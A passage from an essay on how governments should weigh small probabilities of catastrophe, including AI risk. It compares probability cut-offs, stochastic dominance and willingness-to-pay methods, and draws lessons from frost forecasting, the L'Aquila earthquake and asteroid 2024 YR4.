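Another remedy is to treat any probability below a cut-off as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. The French naturalist Buffon later proposed a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. That was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day, which Buffon thought such a man ignores. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended the idea more recently. Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who maximize expected utility in the St Petersburg game or Pascal's mugging will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason.

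Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* also defends cut-offs, but on the grounds that our evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite probability for a very improbable outcome, so rounding that probability down to zero is sometimes reasonable. Someone who can't tell whether a probability is one in a billion or one in a trillion has little reason to base a decision on the difference.

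Under Buffon's cut-off, a 5% risk of extinction counts in full and a one-in-a-billion risk doesn't count. But people can divide a large risk into small ones. Suppose an AI company plans a million small updates, each adding a 1-in-100-million chance of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 1%. If the company applies the cut-off to each update separately, it ignores each risk and so accepts the full 1%.

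This also happens when nobody is trying to exploit the rule. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about 1 in 60,000 per year. A government that sets its safety budget annually would ignore the risk, while one that plans for the whole period would count it.

Buffon's cut-off does seem too high, but lowering it only means that someone has to divide the risk more finely to get below it. Lewis (2023) observes in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million. A commenter on the forum version estimates the risk of crossing a road without looking at very roughly 8 in a million. Someone who crossed once a day for 80 years without looking would face a total risk of about 21%, although each crossing would fall far below Buffon's cut-off.

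Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that a cut-off makes choices depend on how someone describes the world. It also removes any reason to prefer a much smaller risk to a small one when both are below the cut-off, so a government would be indifferent between a 1-in-20,000 and a 1-in-20-billion risk of extinction.

Kosonen examines several ways to discount small probabilities. The simplest, which she calls naive discounting, ignores improbable outcomes, but every outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. Lexical discounting uses the ignored outcomes only to break ties. This gives the government a reason to prefer the smaller of Barrington's two risks, but not if doing so costs even a cent. State discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead, but its results still depend on how someone divides up the states.

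Tail discounting avoids that dependence. The government ranks outcomes from worst to best, then sets aside the worst 1/10,000 of the probability and the best 1/10,000, using them only to break ties. If the risk of extinction is 5%, nearly all of it remains, and a measure that lowers it by 1 in 100 million gets credit in proportion to that reduction. A one-in-a-billion risk would fall entirely within the tail and could only break ties. The company with a million updates could ignore the first 10,000, whose risks add up to 1 in 10,000, but would have to count the rest.

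Beckstead and Thomas point out that, close to the cut-off, tail discounting can still treat a tiny difference in probability as more important than any difference in what is at stake. With a cut-off of 0.01%, a government following the rule would prefer a 0.0099% chance of human extinction to a 0.0101% chance of one person's death, because only the death is likely enough to count.

People who ignore probabilities below a cut-off can also end up paying for nothing. Suppose a warning sign has a 1-in-20 chance of appearing next year. If it appears, Plan A has a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a billion lives and Plan B is certain to save 1,000. If it doesn't, neither plan does anything. A government that holds Plan A has a 1-in-20,000 chance of success, which is below its cut-off, so it pays $1 million to switch to Plan B. If the sign then appears, Plan A's chance rises to 1 in 1,000, which is above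 the cut-off, and the government pays another $1 million to switch back. Whether or not the sign appears, the government would have done better to keep Plan A and pay nothing.

The example violates the axiom of independence, under which adding the same chance of nothing happening to two plans shouldn't reverse which one is preferred. Kosonen considers whether people could protect themselves by committing to a plan, and calls this kind of exploitation a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities. A government can commit itself more easily than an individual, as it could with Elga's bets. But it would then have to stick to Plan B after the sign appeared, giving up a chance of saving a billion lives that it should count under its own rule.

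### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes a rule based on stochastic dominance, with no limit on value and no fixed cut-off. One act stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability of reaching some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though the first pays more if the coin lands heads, because both give a 50% chance of at least $1 and only the second gives any chance of $2.

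Almost no one thinks it is rational to choose a dominated act. Tarsney makes the more ambitious claim that any act that isn't dominated is permissible. That sounds far too lenient. It would permit choosing a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, since neither option dominates the other.

The rule becomes much stricter for someone who cares about the total value in the world, because she doesn't know how much value the world contains apart from her choice. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. A gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death doesn't by itself dominate doing nothing, because it could make things worse. But for any given level of total value, the gamble can lift the world to that level if the world would otherwise fall short by up to two lives, and can drop it below that level if it would otherwise be at that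 level or less than one life above it. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so if the probability is spread fairly evenly across both, the gamble makes reaching the level more likely. When this holds at every level, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

This happens only if the background probabilities fall slowly enough in the tails, which those of a bell curve do not. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the size of the universe, and therefore about how many beings it contains, makes the tails heavy enough.

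He illustrates this with someone who is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of zero. She can take a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and some chance of saving two lives. The gamble has a positive expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above 25.226%. The two rules almost agree for ordinary probabilities. If the gamble could instead save 2,000 lives, its expected value is positive above 0.025%, but dominance requires about 0.30%, twelve times as much. Between those figures, the dominance rule lets her decline a gamble that she would have to take under expected-value theory.

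Tarsney then compares saving one life for certain with a small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The second option can't dominate if its probability of success is below roughly one divided by the width of the background uncertainty, measured as the narrowest range of lives that holds half of the probability. He thinks this width should be at least a billion lives, so the threshold is about one in a billion or lower. The threshold is nearly the same whether 10^52 future lives are at stake or an infinite number.

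The same method works for Proceed and Restrict. If 1,000 units stand for eight billion lives, Restrict results in a loss equivalent to 16 million lives. The next table uses Laplace distributions, the type in Tarsney's example, at three widths.

| Width of the background uncertainty | Restrict dominates Proceed if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 billion lives | 4.3% |
| 10 billion lives | 0.66% |
| 1 trillion lives | 0.402% |

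As the uncertainty widens, the threshold gets closer to 0.4%, the threshold under expected loss. At a 5% risk, the government must restrict in every row. At a one-in-a-billion risk, Restrict has the higher expected loss, so it can't dominate. If extinction also meant the loss of 10^52 future lives, expected loss would overwhelmingly favour Restrict even at that risk. But under the dominance rule, the government could still proceed unless the width of the uncertainty were above about 40 quadrillion lives.

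But the width may well be that large. The observable universe contains at least 200 billion galaxies, and nobody knows how many beings live in them or how far the universe extends beyond them. The rule's main drawback is therefore that the government's freedom to refuse a gamble depends on how little it knows about distant galaxies, and if it knows little enough, it must accept many of the gambles it hoped to avoid. Tarsney accepts this. If a gamble that looks absurd turns out to be dominant, he would conclude that the case for taking it is better than anyone had realised.

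He also assumes that people can assign precise probabilities to their options. If the probability is instead a range from 0.12% to 20%, Restrict dominates at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned group remains.

### What living people would pay

Economists usually keep estimated losses finite by measuring a danger as the amount living people would pay to remove it, as Jones did for AI. This works because nobody can pay more than they have. The best defence of the method is that it respects people's own choices about risk.

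A simple model shows how payments change as the risk grows. Suppose a person has $2 million to spend over the rest of her life. Her life is worth 6 − 1/w to her, where w is her wealth as a multiple of that $2 million, and death is worth zero. Each extra dollar adds less than the last, and no amount of money can make her life worth more than 6. For small risks, she values her life at about $10 million, the figure Jones used.

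She would pay a share 5p/(1 + 5p) of her wealth to remove a risk p of death. The figures in Weitzman's example of a 0.5% chance of catastrophe fit the same formula, with much larger numbers in place of the 5. The table also shows the smallest sum she would accept for bearing the risk.

| Risk of death | $10 million × risk | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
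| One in a billion | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,000 | $106,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $400,000 | $714,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $667,000 | $2.5 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $1 million | No sum is enough |

She would give up a fifth of her wealth to remove a 5% risk, but would pay only a cent to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. If all eight billion people valued their lives as highly, they would together pay only $80 million to remove the smaller risk.

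The method breaks down for large risks. To escape certain death, she would pay about $1.7 million, a sixth of the supposed value of her life, because she can't pay more than she has. If we instead ask how much she would have to be paid to accept a risk, she would refuse any sum once the risk exceeds about 17%, so the loss is again unlimited. A different model would put this threshold elsewhere, but there is one whenever money can improve life only up to a limit. The concerned group's 20% is above the threshold in this model.

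What the government should ask people depends on who is entitled to what. It should ask what they would pay for safety if safety is a benefit they buy, but what payment they would accept if AI companies are imposing a danger on them without their agreement. In the second case, Häggström's demand for consent becomes hard to avoid. Neither question covers people not yet born, who can't pay or be paid.

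### Whether AI risk is a Pascalian case

Critics sometimes compare work on AI safety to Pascal's mugging because it offers a small chance of an enormous benefit. The usual reply, as Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* explains, is that a 1% chance is too large for the comparison to hold. Lewis says people routinely act on one-in-a-million risks. A 1% chance is 10,000 times as large, and the sceptics' 0.12% is 1,200 times as large. The forum entry *Pascal's mugging* adds that people sometimes misapply the term to high-stakes cases regardless of their probability.

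That reply is correct for total risks of 1% to 10%. Anywhere in that range, a government should adopt Restrict at a cost of 2 units, whether it uses a limit of 1,000 units, Buffon's cut-off or the payment method. Stochastic dominance gives the same result unless the background uncertainty spans only a few billion lives. A government using any of these rules cannot dismiss a 5% risk as Pascalian.

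The remedies matter more for risk estimates at the bottom of the range. Hickman's imaginary sceptic put the risk at one in a million, which is below Buffon's cut-off but level with Lewis's everyday risks. The remedies also matter for individuals, whose effect on the total risk is usually tiny. A reply to the 2026 post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* argues that when the total risk is high, society's efforts to reduce it aren't a Pascal's mugging, but that this doesn't settle what one person should do with her career.

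Suppose 10,000 researchers could together cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%. Each would lower it by 2.5 in a million on average, saving about 20,000 lives in expectation. Under a simple rule that ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, each of them should do something else, but if they all do, the risk stays at 5%. Kosonen discusses dilemmas of this kind, and one response is to judge each person's act by what the group can achieve. Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that the effects of our acts on the far future matter most.

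Tail discounting counts each researcher's contribution without having to consider the researchers as a group, because the total risk is above the cut-off. The average contribution, a risk reduction of 2.5 in a million, is also far above the level at which Tarsney estimates a long shot can dominate saving one life for certain. But the next researcher to join may contribute less than the average. If the 10,001st researcher would lower the risk by only one in a trillion, the dominance rule may allow her to choose other work.

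Counting every future generation can make even smaller effects look decisive. With 10^52 future lives, a change in risk of 10^-30 is worth 10^22 lives in expectation, and Tarsney thinks people may plausibly decline to pursue it. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a mugger who uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential to exploit someone who maximises expected utility. Limits and cut-offs protect against this mugger but have the drawbacks already described. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism can't all be satisfied in full generality, so some discomfort will remain under any rule.

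A critic can also object that a risk someone puts at 1% may be much smaller. Someone who can't rule out a catastrophe may choose 1% because it is the smallest figure she normally uses, even though her evidence fits one in a billion just as well. The mugger's victim could have arrived at 1% in the same way. If Rethink Priorities is right that evidence rarely supports a definite figure for a very improbable outcome, forecasters may be unable to notice this mistake.

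This is a good reason to distrust the number, but it doesn't make the risk tiny. If the government is 90% sure that the forecasters invented their 1% and that the real risk is zero, its average estimate is still 0.1%. To bring the average down to one in a billion, it would have to give the forecasters only a one-in-ten-million chance of being right, and the evidence doesn't support such confidence. Rounding down has the same problem, because someone must first show that an AI catastrophe is very improbable.

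The objection is stronger against claims about how much a particular measure would help. If someone says a project lowers the risk by one in a million, the figure may be made up, and the project could just as easily raise the risk by that much. None of the four remedies resolves that doubt, because they only limit how much a loss or a probability can count. The government still wouldn't know whether the project makes the catastrophe more or less likely.

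## What imprecise forecasts are worth in other fields

Estimates of AI risk may be useful to a government even if they are rough. Meteorologists have a standard method, the cost-loss model, for calculating what rough forecasts are worth to people who must decide whether to protect themselves. *GenCast* (2023), a paper about an AI weather model, traces the method to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

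### The cost-loss model

A fruit grower can pay C to protect her orchard from frost for one night. If she doesn't and a frost comes, she loses L. As with the town's flood barrier, she should protect the orchard whenever the probability of frost is above C/L, the action threshold for a measure that works perfectly. Meteorologists call C/L her cost-loss ratio.

Suppose frost comes on 5% of nights, protection costs 10 units a night, and a frost destroys unprotected fruit worth 100 units. The grower's cost-loss ratio is 10%. If she knows only the 5% base rate, she should never protect, and she loses 5 units a night on average. If she always knew whether frost was coming, she would protect only on frosty nights and spend 0.5 units a night on average.

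Now suppose a forecaster warns of frost before 80% of frosts, but also on 10% of nights without frost. The next table shows what happens over 1,000 nights if the grower protects the crop after every warning.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 nights at 10 units each | 95 nights at 10 units each |
| No warning | 10 nights at 100 units each | 855 nights at no expense |

Her total expense is 2,350 units, or 2.35 a night. The forecasts save her 2.65 units a night and perfect forecasts would save 4.5, so she gets 59% of the possible gain. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, uses the same calculation. It multiplies the number of warnings by C and the number of missed events by L, adds the two results, and divides by the number of cases.

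About 70% of these warnings are false alarms, yet the forecasts are worth more than half as much as perfect ones. The grower can tolerate the false alarms because one frost costs her as much as ten nights of protection.

The 2.65 units are the value of the information, which is how much the forecasts reduce the grower's expected loss each night. She should pay up to that much for each night's forecast. If she minimises expected loss, free information can't make her worse off on average, because she can always ignore it. The forecasts are worth nothing to her if she would do the same thing whatever the forecast.

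The grower also doesn't need to know exactly how good the forecaster is to decide whether to follow his forecasts. Suppose she knows only that he warns before 60% to 90% of frosts and on 5% to 20% of other nights. The probability of frost is then between 14% and 49% after a warning, and between 0.6% and 2.6% without one. Both ranges are wide, but the first is entirely above her threshold of 10% and the second is entirely below it, so she should follow the forecasts.

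### People whom a forecast can't help

With the original figures, the probability of frost is about 30% after a warning (40 nights out of 135) and about 1.2% without one (10 out of 865). The forecasts are useful only to people whose cost-loss ratio lies between those two numbers. Whatever the forecast, someone with a higher ratio should never protect and someone with a lower ratio always should. In the next table, protection still costs 10 units, but the loss varies.

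| Loss from a frost | Cost-loss ratio | Average expense if she never protects | If she always protects | If she follows the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 10% | 5 | 10 | 2.35 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 10 | 3.35 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50 | 10 | 11.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 10 | 101.35 |

When a frost costs 10,000 units, following the forecasts is ten times as expensive as protecting the trees every night, because the forecaster misses one frost in five. The forecasts are the same in every row, but a very large loss makes them worthless for deciding whether to act, because the grower would cover her trees whatever they predicted.

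*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) explains that forecasts help most when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. In this example, the two are equal in the row with a loss of 200 units, where the grower gets 70% of the possible gain. At that ratio, 5%, she has no reason to prefer always protecting to never protecting, so even weak evidence can be enough for her to decide.

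Real weather forecasts also help only some users. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tested forecasts of unusually warm conditions one day ahead. A single forecast was useful for cost-loss ratios between 6% and 56%. An ensemble, made by running a model many times with small variations, was useful between 1% and 71%. Meteorologists take the share of runs that contain an event as its probability, so a cautious user can act when only a few runs contain it, while a less cautious one can wait until most do.

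*GenCast* gives 1% to 20% as typical cost-loss ratios for severe weather, which means many people who face storms or heatwaves could use such forecasts. Forecasts are much less useful at ratios below 1%, where *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that its models provided little or no value for rain and wind. This is partly because 50 runs of a model can't distinguish a probability of 0.5% from one of 0.05%.

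Forecasts can be less useful for rarer events. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) studied forecasts of magnetic disturbances that the solar wind causes around the Earth. As the disturbances became more extreme, its basic model became less valuable, and the highest cost-loss ratio at which the model was useful also fell.

These studies may also overstate how well forecasts would work in practice. *GenCast* and *MW-Nowcast* both test every available probability as a trigger for protection and report the one that works best. This requires knowing how the weather turned out, but a grower must choose her trigger beforehand. If the forecasts are reliable, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, she can use her own cost-loss ratio as her trigger. If they aren't, she needs enough past forecasts to correct for the error.

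A good accuracy score doesn't show that a forecast is useful to people who could suffer a very large loss. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) cites Murphy's 1969 result that, if users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecast's average value to them equals its skill as measured by the Brier score. Skill here means improvement over quoting the base rate. But only 1% of those users have a ratio below 1%, meaning that their possible loss is more than 100 times the cost of protecting against it. A forecaster could therefore earn an excellent score while being useless to that 1%.

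Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, proposes that weather forecasters add to their forecasts a measure of their own ignorance and an estimate of how plausible each outcome is, much as Lohn suggests for AI. A 50% forecast might come from a statistician who has flipped a coin a hundred times, or from a pundit who knows nothing about either team in a match. Lawson expects the additions to help the most cautious users most, because they need to know how much worse than the forecast things could be.

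His paper demonstrates the method on invented forecasts, so it doesn't yet show that the method improves decisions. For the grower, a statement that a frost is plausible on a quiet night could change her decision if her cost-loss ratio is slightly above 1.2%. It wouldn't change her decision if she would lose 10,000 units to a frost, because she already protects every night.

### Earthquake forecasts and L'Aquila

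Seismologists cannot reliably predict the time and place of a particular earthquake, but because earthquakes cluster, they can estimate how much a recent series of tremors raises the probability of a larger one. *Prospects for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2010) reports that short-term forecasts can give probabilities 100 to 1,000 times as high as long-term ones. *Relative frequencies of seismic main shocks after strong shocks in Italy* found increases of about 10,000 times for very short periods after a strong shock, but less than 10 times over two years.

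Even a thousandfold increase can leave the probability small. If a town's chance of a destructive earthquake in an ordinary week is one in 200,000, such an increase raises it to only 0.5%. Physics World's *How to forecast an earthquake* notes that these probabilities very rarely exceed a few per cent. An official who hears that the danger is a thousand times greater than usual may want to evacuate the town, while one who hears that there is a 99.5% chance that nothing will happen may want to tell everyone to relax.

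Italian officials faced this problem in 2009. Small tremors had shaken the city of L'Aquila for months, and one on 30 March reached about magnitude 4. A committee of experts met in the city the next day. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

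In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. Shore (2012), in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain*, describes the case as being about misleading statements that officials and experts made to calm the public, which led people to take fewer precautions. Many scientists abroad were outraged because they thought the court was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, but Shore points out that the prosecutor had begun by accepting that nobody could have predicted it. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

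The cost-loss model shows why both evacuation and reassurance could be wrong. Suppose an earthquake would kill 4 in every 1,000 residents, roughly the death rate in L'Aquila. If each life is valued at $10 million, the earthquake would cause an expected loss of $40,000 per resident. The other figures in the next table are illustrative.

| Measure | Cost per person covered | Expected loss it prevents if the earthquake comes | Action threshold |
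|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate everyone for a week | $700 | $40,000 | 1.75% |
| Evacuate only the weakest buildings, where the death rate is ten times as high | $700 | $400,000 | 0.175% |
| Advise people how to secure furniture and where to shelter, which prevents a tenth of deaths | $4 | $4,000 | 0.1% |

At a probability of 0.5%, the town should move people out of the weakest buildings and advise the rest, but it should not evacuate everyone. It should still take the first two measures if the true probability is anywhere from 0.2% to 1.7%, a more than eightfold range. In an ordinary week, when the probability is one in 200,000, none of the three measures is worth its cost.

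After the earthquake, the head of the civil protection department appointed the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection. The commission's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009) describes its task as reporting what scientists know about short-term forecasting and advising governments on how to use possible warning signs. Its members' final report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), recommended that authorities set probability thresholds for different levels of alert, based on costs and benefits as well as gains that are harder to measure, such as people's psychological preparedness.

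The commission urged Italy and other countries to use short-term forecasts despite the low probabilities, according to Physics World. Its approach fits cheap measures best, since a probability of 0.5% can justify advice, inspections and extra ambulance crews but will rarely justify closing a city. Thresholds would also have separated two jobs that became confused in L'Aquila, because the seismologists could have reported a probability and the authorities would already have decided what to do about it.

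Warnings based on earlier shocks still miss most earthquakes. In the Italian records, only about a third of main shocks came within a day after a strong shock. A region with a serious long-term risk therefore needs strong buildings at all times, just as a grower who can't withstand a single frost needs to protect her trees every night. The forecasts help with the temporary measures the region takes in addition.

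### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity. ESA and NASA published their risk estimates as they updated them with new observations. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describe how the estimates changed. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates when the estimated risk crossed important thresholds.

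| Date in 2025 | Estimated probability of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| Late February | 0.004% (NASA), 0.001% (ESA) |
| 8 March | Impact ruled out |

The peak of 3.1% was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. ESA explains that such probabilities often rise before falling to zero, so the estimate wasn't necessarily a mistake, though it could easily have looked like one a week later. The probability changes as new observations narrow down where the asteroid could be, even though its path stays the same. If its possible positions form a strip 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth inside it, and every position is equally likely, the probability of an impact is about 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to 33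 Earth widths and the Earth is still inside it, the probability rises to about 3%. When the strip shrinks again and the Earth is outside it, the probability falls to zero.

The later near-certainty that the asteroid would miss doesn't show that the 3% estimate was wrong. If astronomers correctly give each of a hundred asteroids a 3% chance of impact and keep observing them, about 97 of the estimates should fall to zero and about three should rise to 100%. A government would be making a mistake if it dismissed the next warning because the last one came to nothing.

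The space agencies in the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) had agreed in 2017 on what to do at particular probabilities. Observatories share their data through the International Asteroid Warning Network. The next table lists the triggers in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*.

| Action | Probability of impact | Size | Time until impact |
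|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a public warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between being alarmist and warning too late, and as a number that people can understand. It didn't calculate these figures from costs and losses, but it still matched the measures to the probability. Planning a mission costs little compared with launching one, so it can start at 1%, while emergency planning in the countries under the asteroid's possible path starts at 10%.

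After the first calculation above 1%, the warning network waited until three centres' independent calculations of the probability agreed before preparing its notice, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). The network notified the United Nations on 29 January. SMPAG met a week later and decided to follow the case closely, but judged it too early for immediate action. The asteroid could still have been smaller or larger than the 50-metre limit, and the probability never reached the 10% trigger.

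The alert mainly led to more observation. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe how the asteroid faded until only the largest telescopes could see it. The warning network coordinated the use of these telescopes to avoid duplication while leaving enough overlap for astronomers to check one another's measurements. After the observations from the second half of February, the asteroid was no longer considered a threat.

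Observing first can be right even when the probability is above the action threshold. Suppose a deflection mission costs 1 unit, would certainly work, and would prevent a loss of 50 units. The threshold is 2%, so at 3% the mission is worth launching if the choice is now or never. But if free observations will soon settle the question and leave enough time for the mission, waiting has an expected cost of 0.03 units, because there is a 97% chance that no mission will be needed. The information is therefore worth 0.97 units, nearly the full cost of the mission.

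That calculation depends on having time. After March 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a small chance of hitting the Moon, an impact that might have damaged satellites around the Earth. The paper *2024 YR4* (2026) warned that ordinary follow-up observations would not be possible until 2028, too late to prepare a deflection mission, and searched old images for earlier sightings instead. But the James Webb Space Telescope was able to observe the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, when NASA's estimate for the Moon stood at 4.3%, and NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact on 5 March. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, report that the observations made the prediction 32 times as precise, and also rule out any impact on the Earth in the next hundred years.

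### What governments can use for AI

The frost forecasts are valuable partly because the grower knows how often they are wrong. She has seen them succeed and fail on hundreds of nights, so when the forecaster says 60% but frost comes only 30% of the time, she can use 30%. Seismologists can test their methods on large catalogues of past earthquakes. Asteroid impacts as large as the one feared from 2024 YR4 are rare, but astronomers can check an orbit long before the predicted impact. When the Webb telescope found the asteroid in 2026, it was very close to where earlier calculations had placed it. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes to count and no trusted equations to test along the way, so a government can't correct their figures in any of these ways.

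The downsides of acting are also clearer in the other fields. A grower knows what it costs to heat her orchard, but in the worked example the loss from restricting AI could be 2 units or 95, depending on how much AI's benefits matter and how long the restriction delays them. The grower can also lose no more than her orchard, whereas the possible losses from AI have no clear limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that AI forecasts lack the support that other forecasts have, but imprecision alone doesn't make AI forecasts useless. The grower benefits from a forecaster whose warnings are usually false, and the town in the earthquake example needs to know only whether the probability is between 0.175% and 1.75%. The more serious problem is that nobody has measured how far wrong the AI forecasts might be.

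The cost-loss model can also show the value of settling the dispute over AI. Suppose a government gives the sceptics and the concerned group an equal chance of being right, as it did when it took the arithmetic mean, but could learn which group is right before choosing between Proceed and Restrict.

| What Restrict costs | Better act without the information | Value of knowing which group is right |
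|---|---|---|
| 2 units | Restrict | 0.7 units |
| 25 units | Restrict | 12.2 units |
| 50 units | Restrict, by a small margin | 24.7 units |
| 95 units | Proceed | 2.5 units |

If restricting costs 2 units, the information is worth little because the government would restrict anyway, and an unnecessary restriction would waste only 1.4 units. The information is worth most when the two options are almost equally good, as they are for the grower whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Better forecasts would therefore be more useful for decisions about a long delay than for decisions about a low-cost precaution.

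If a catastrophe meant a loss of a billion units, the information would be worth nothing in any of these rows, because the government should restrict even if the sceptics are right, like the grower who protects every night. But this depends on restricting being safe. A forecast becomes extremely important if restricting could also cause an enormous loss. Suppose Restrict costs 2 units but also adds a 1% chance of an equally bad disaster. The government should then restrict only if p is above about 2%, and finding out which group is right would be worth about 4.7 million units.

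Governments can still match the measure to the probability, as the commission recommended for earthquakes. In the worked example, Proceed has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.4%, Restrict when p is between 0.4% and 8.6%, and a complete ban at 45 units when p is higher. A government that can choose among all three needs to know only which of these bands p is in, but the range from 0.12% to 20% is too wide to settle that because it includes parts of all three bands. Adding cheaper measures to the options helps when p is low. Prepare, the security programme that pays for itself by stopping ordinary cyberattacks, is worthwhile at any probability, so the government can adopt it while the other measures are still being debated.

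They can also agree on triggers beforehand. The people who will bear the costs can then argue about the threshold before they know whom it will affect. When a warning comes, officials have less reason to play it down to avoid panic, and scientists don't have to judge both how likely the disaster is and whether the public should worry.

The asteroid triggers would be difficult to copy for AI, because they work only if people agree on the probability. Three centres using the same observations and physics soon agreed that 2024 YR4's chance of impact had passed 1%. The sceptics and the concerned group spent weeks discussing the same arguments about AI, but their estimates stayed more than a hundredfold apart. If a rule restricted AI once its risk passed 1%, the concerned group would think it already applied, while the sceptics might never think so. Triggers for AI would have to be events that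 both groups can observe, such as a model's results on an agreed test or an accident of a certain size. AI companies already use thresholds based on what their models can do.

Choosing such events still takes some judgement about probability. Hickman's imaginary sceptic and worried person would both raise their estimates after an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, but the sceptic's would reach only 0.1%, below the 0.4% threshold for Restrict. They would agree that the event was a warning but disagree about whether it should trigger the measure. They might agree on a cheaper response, or on a combination of events that would raise both estimates above the threshold.

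## Whether forecasts that cannot be checked carry information

Nobody can test a forecast of an AI catastrophe on past cases, but it can still carry information if the forecaster has been accurate on related questions, or if her reasoning is sound enough to trust without a test. Researchers have looked for evidence of both. So far they can identify some bad forecasts but can't tell whether a probability of 0.12% or 20% is closer to the truth.

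### Why scores and bets fail

Tournament organisers usually reward honesty with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score if she reports what she really believes. The Brier score is one example. If she reports a probability q, her penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

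which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 if she says so and 0.20 if she says 0%.

Nobody can calculate a forecaster's penalty before the outcome is known, and if the outcome is extinction, nobody will be left to calculate it. The only penalty she can ever receive is therefore q², the penalty for reporting probability q when the event does not happen. If she cares only about her score, she should report 0% whatever she believes.

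Bets have the same problem, since someone who bets on extinction cannot collect if she wins. One solution is to pay her in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

This bet is effectively a loan, so whether it is worth taking depends on interest rates as well as beliefs. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 3% above inflation, the bet is worth taking if he puts the chance of doom at more than about 27%. If he would otherwise borrow at 5.5% above inflation, it is a fair loan even if he thinks there is no risk.

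Advance payment reveals even less about smaller risks over longer periods. Suppose two people would each borrow at up to 3% above inflation if they were sure that somebody would be alive in 2100 to collect the debt. If one thinks there is a 0.12% chance that nobody will be, she should pay barely more than 3%. If the other puts the chance at 20%, he should pay up to 3.3%. A more than hundredfold disagreement about extinction changes the highest rate they should accept by only 0.3 percentage points, and a lender's ordinary doubts about repayment could easily affect the rate more.

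### Predicting the other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so it doesn't require a known outcome. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If several teams try to guess each other's answers, and each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

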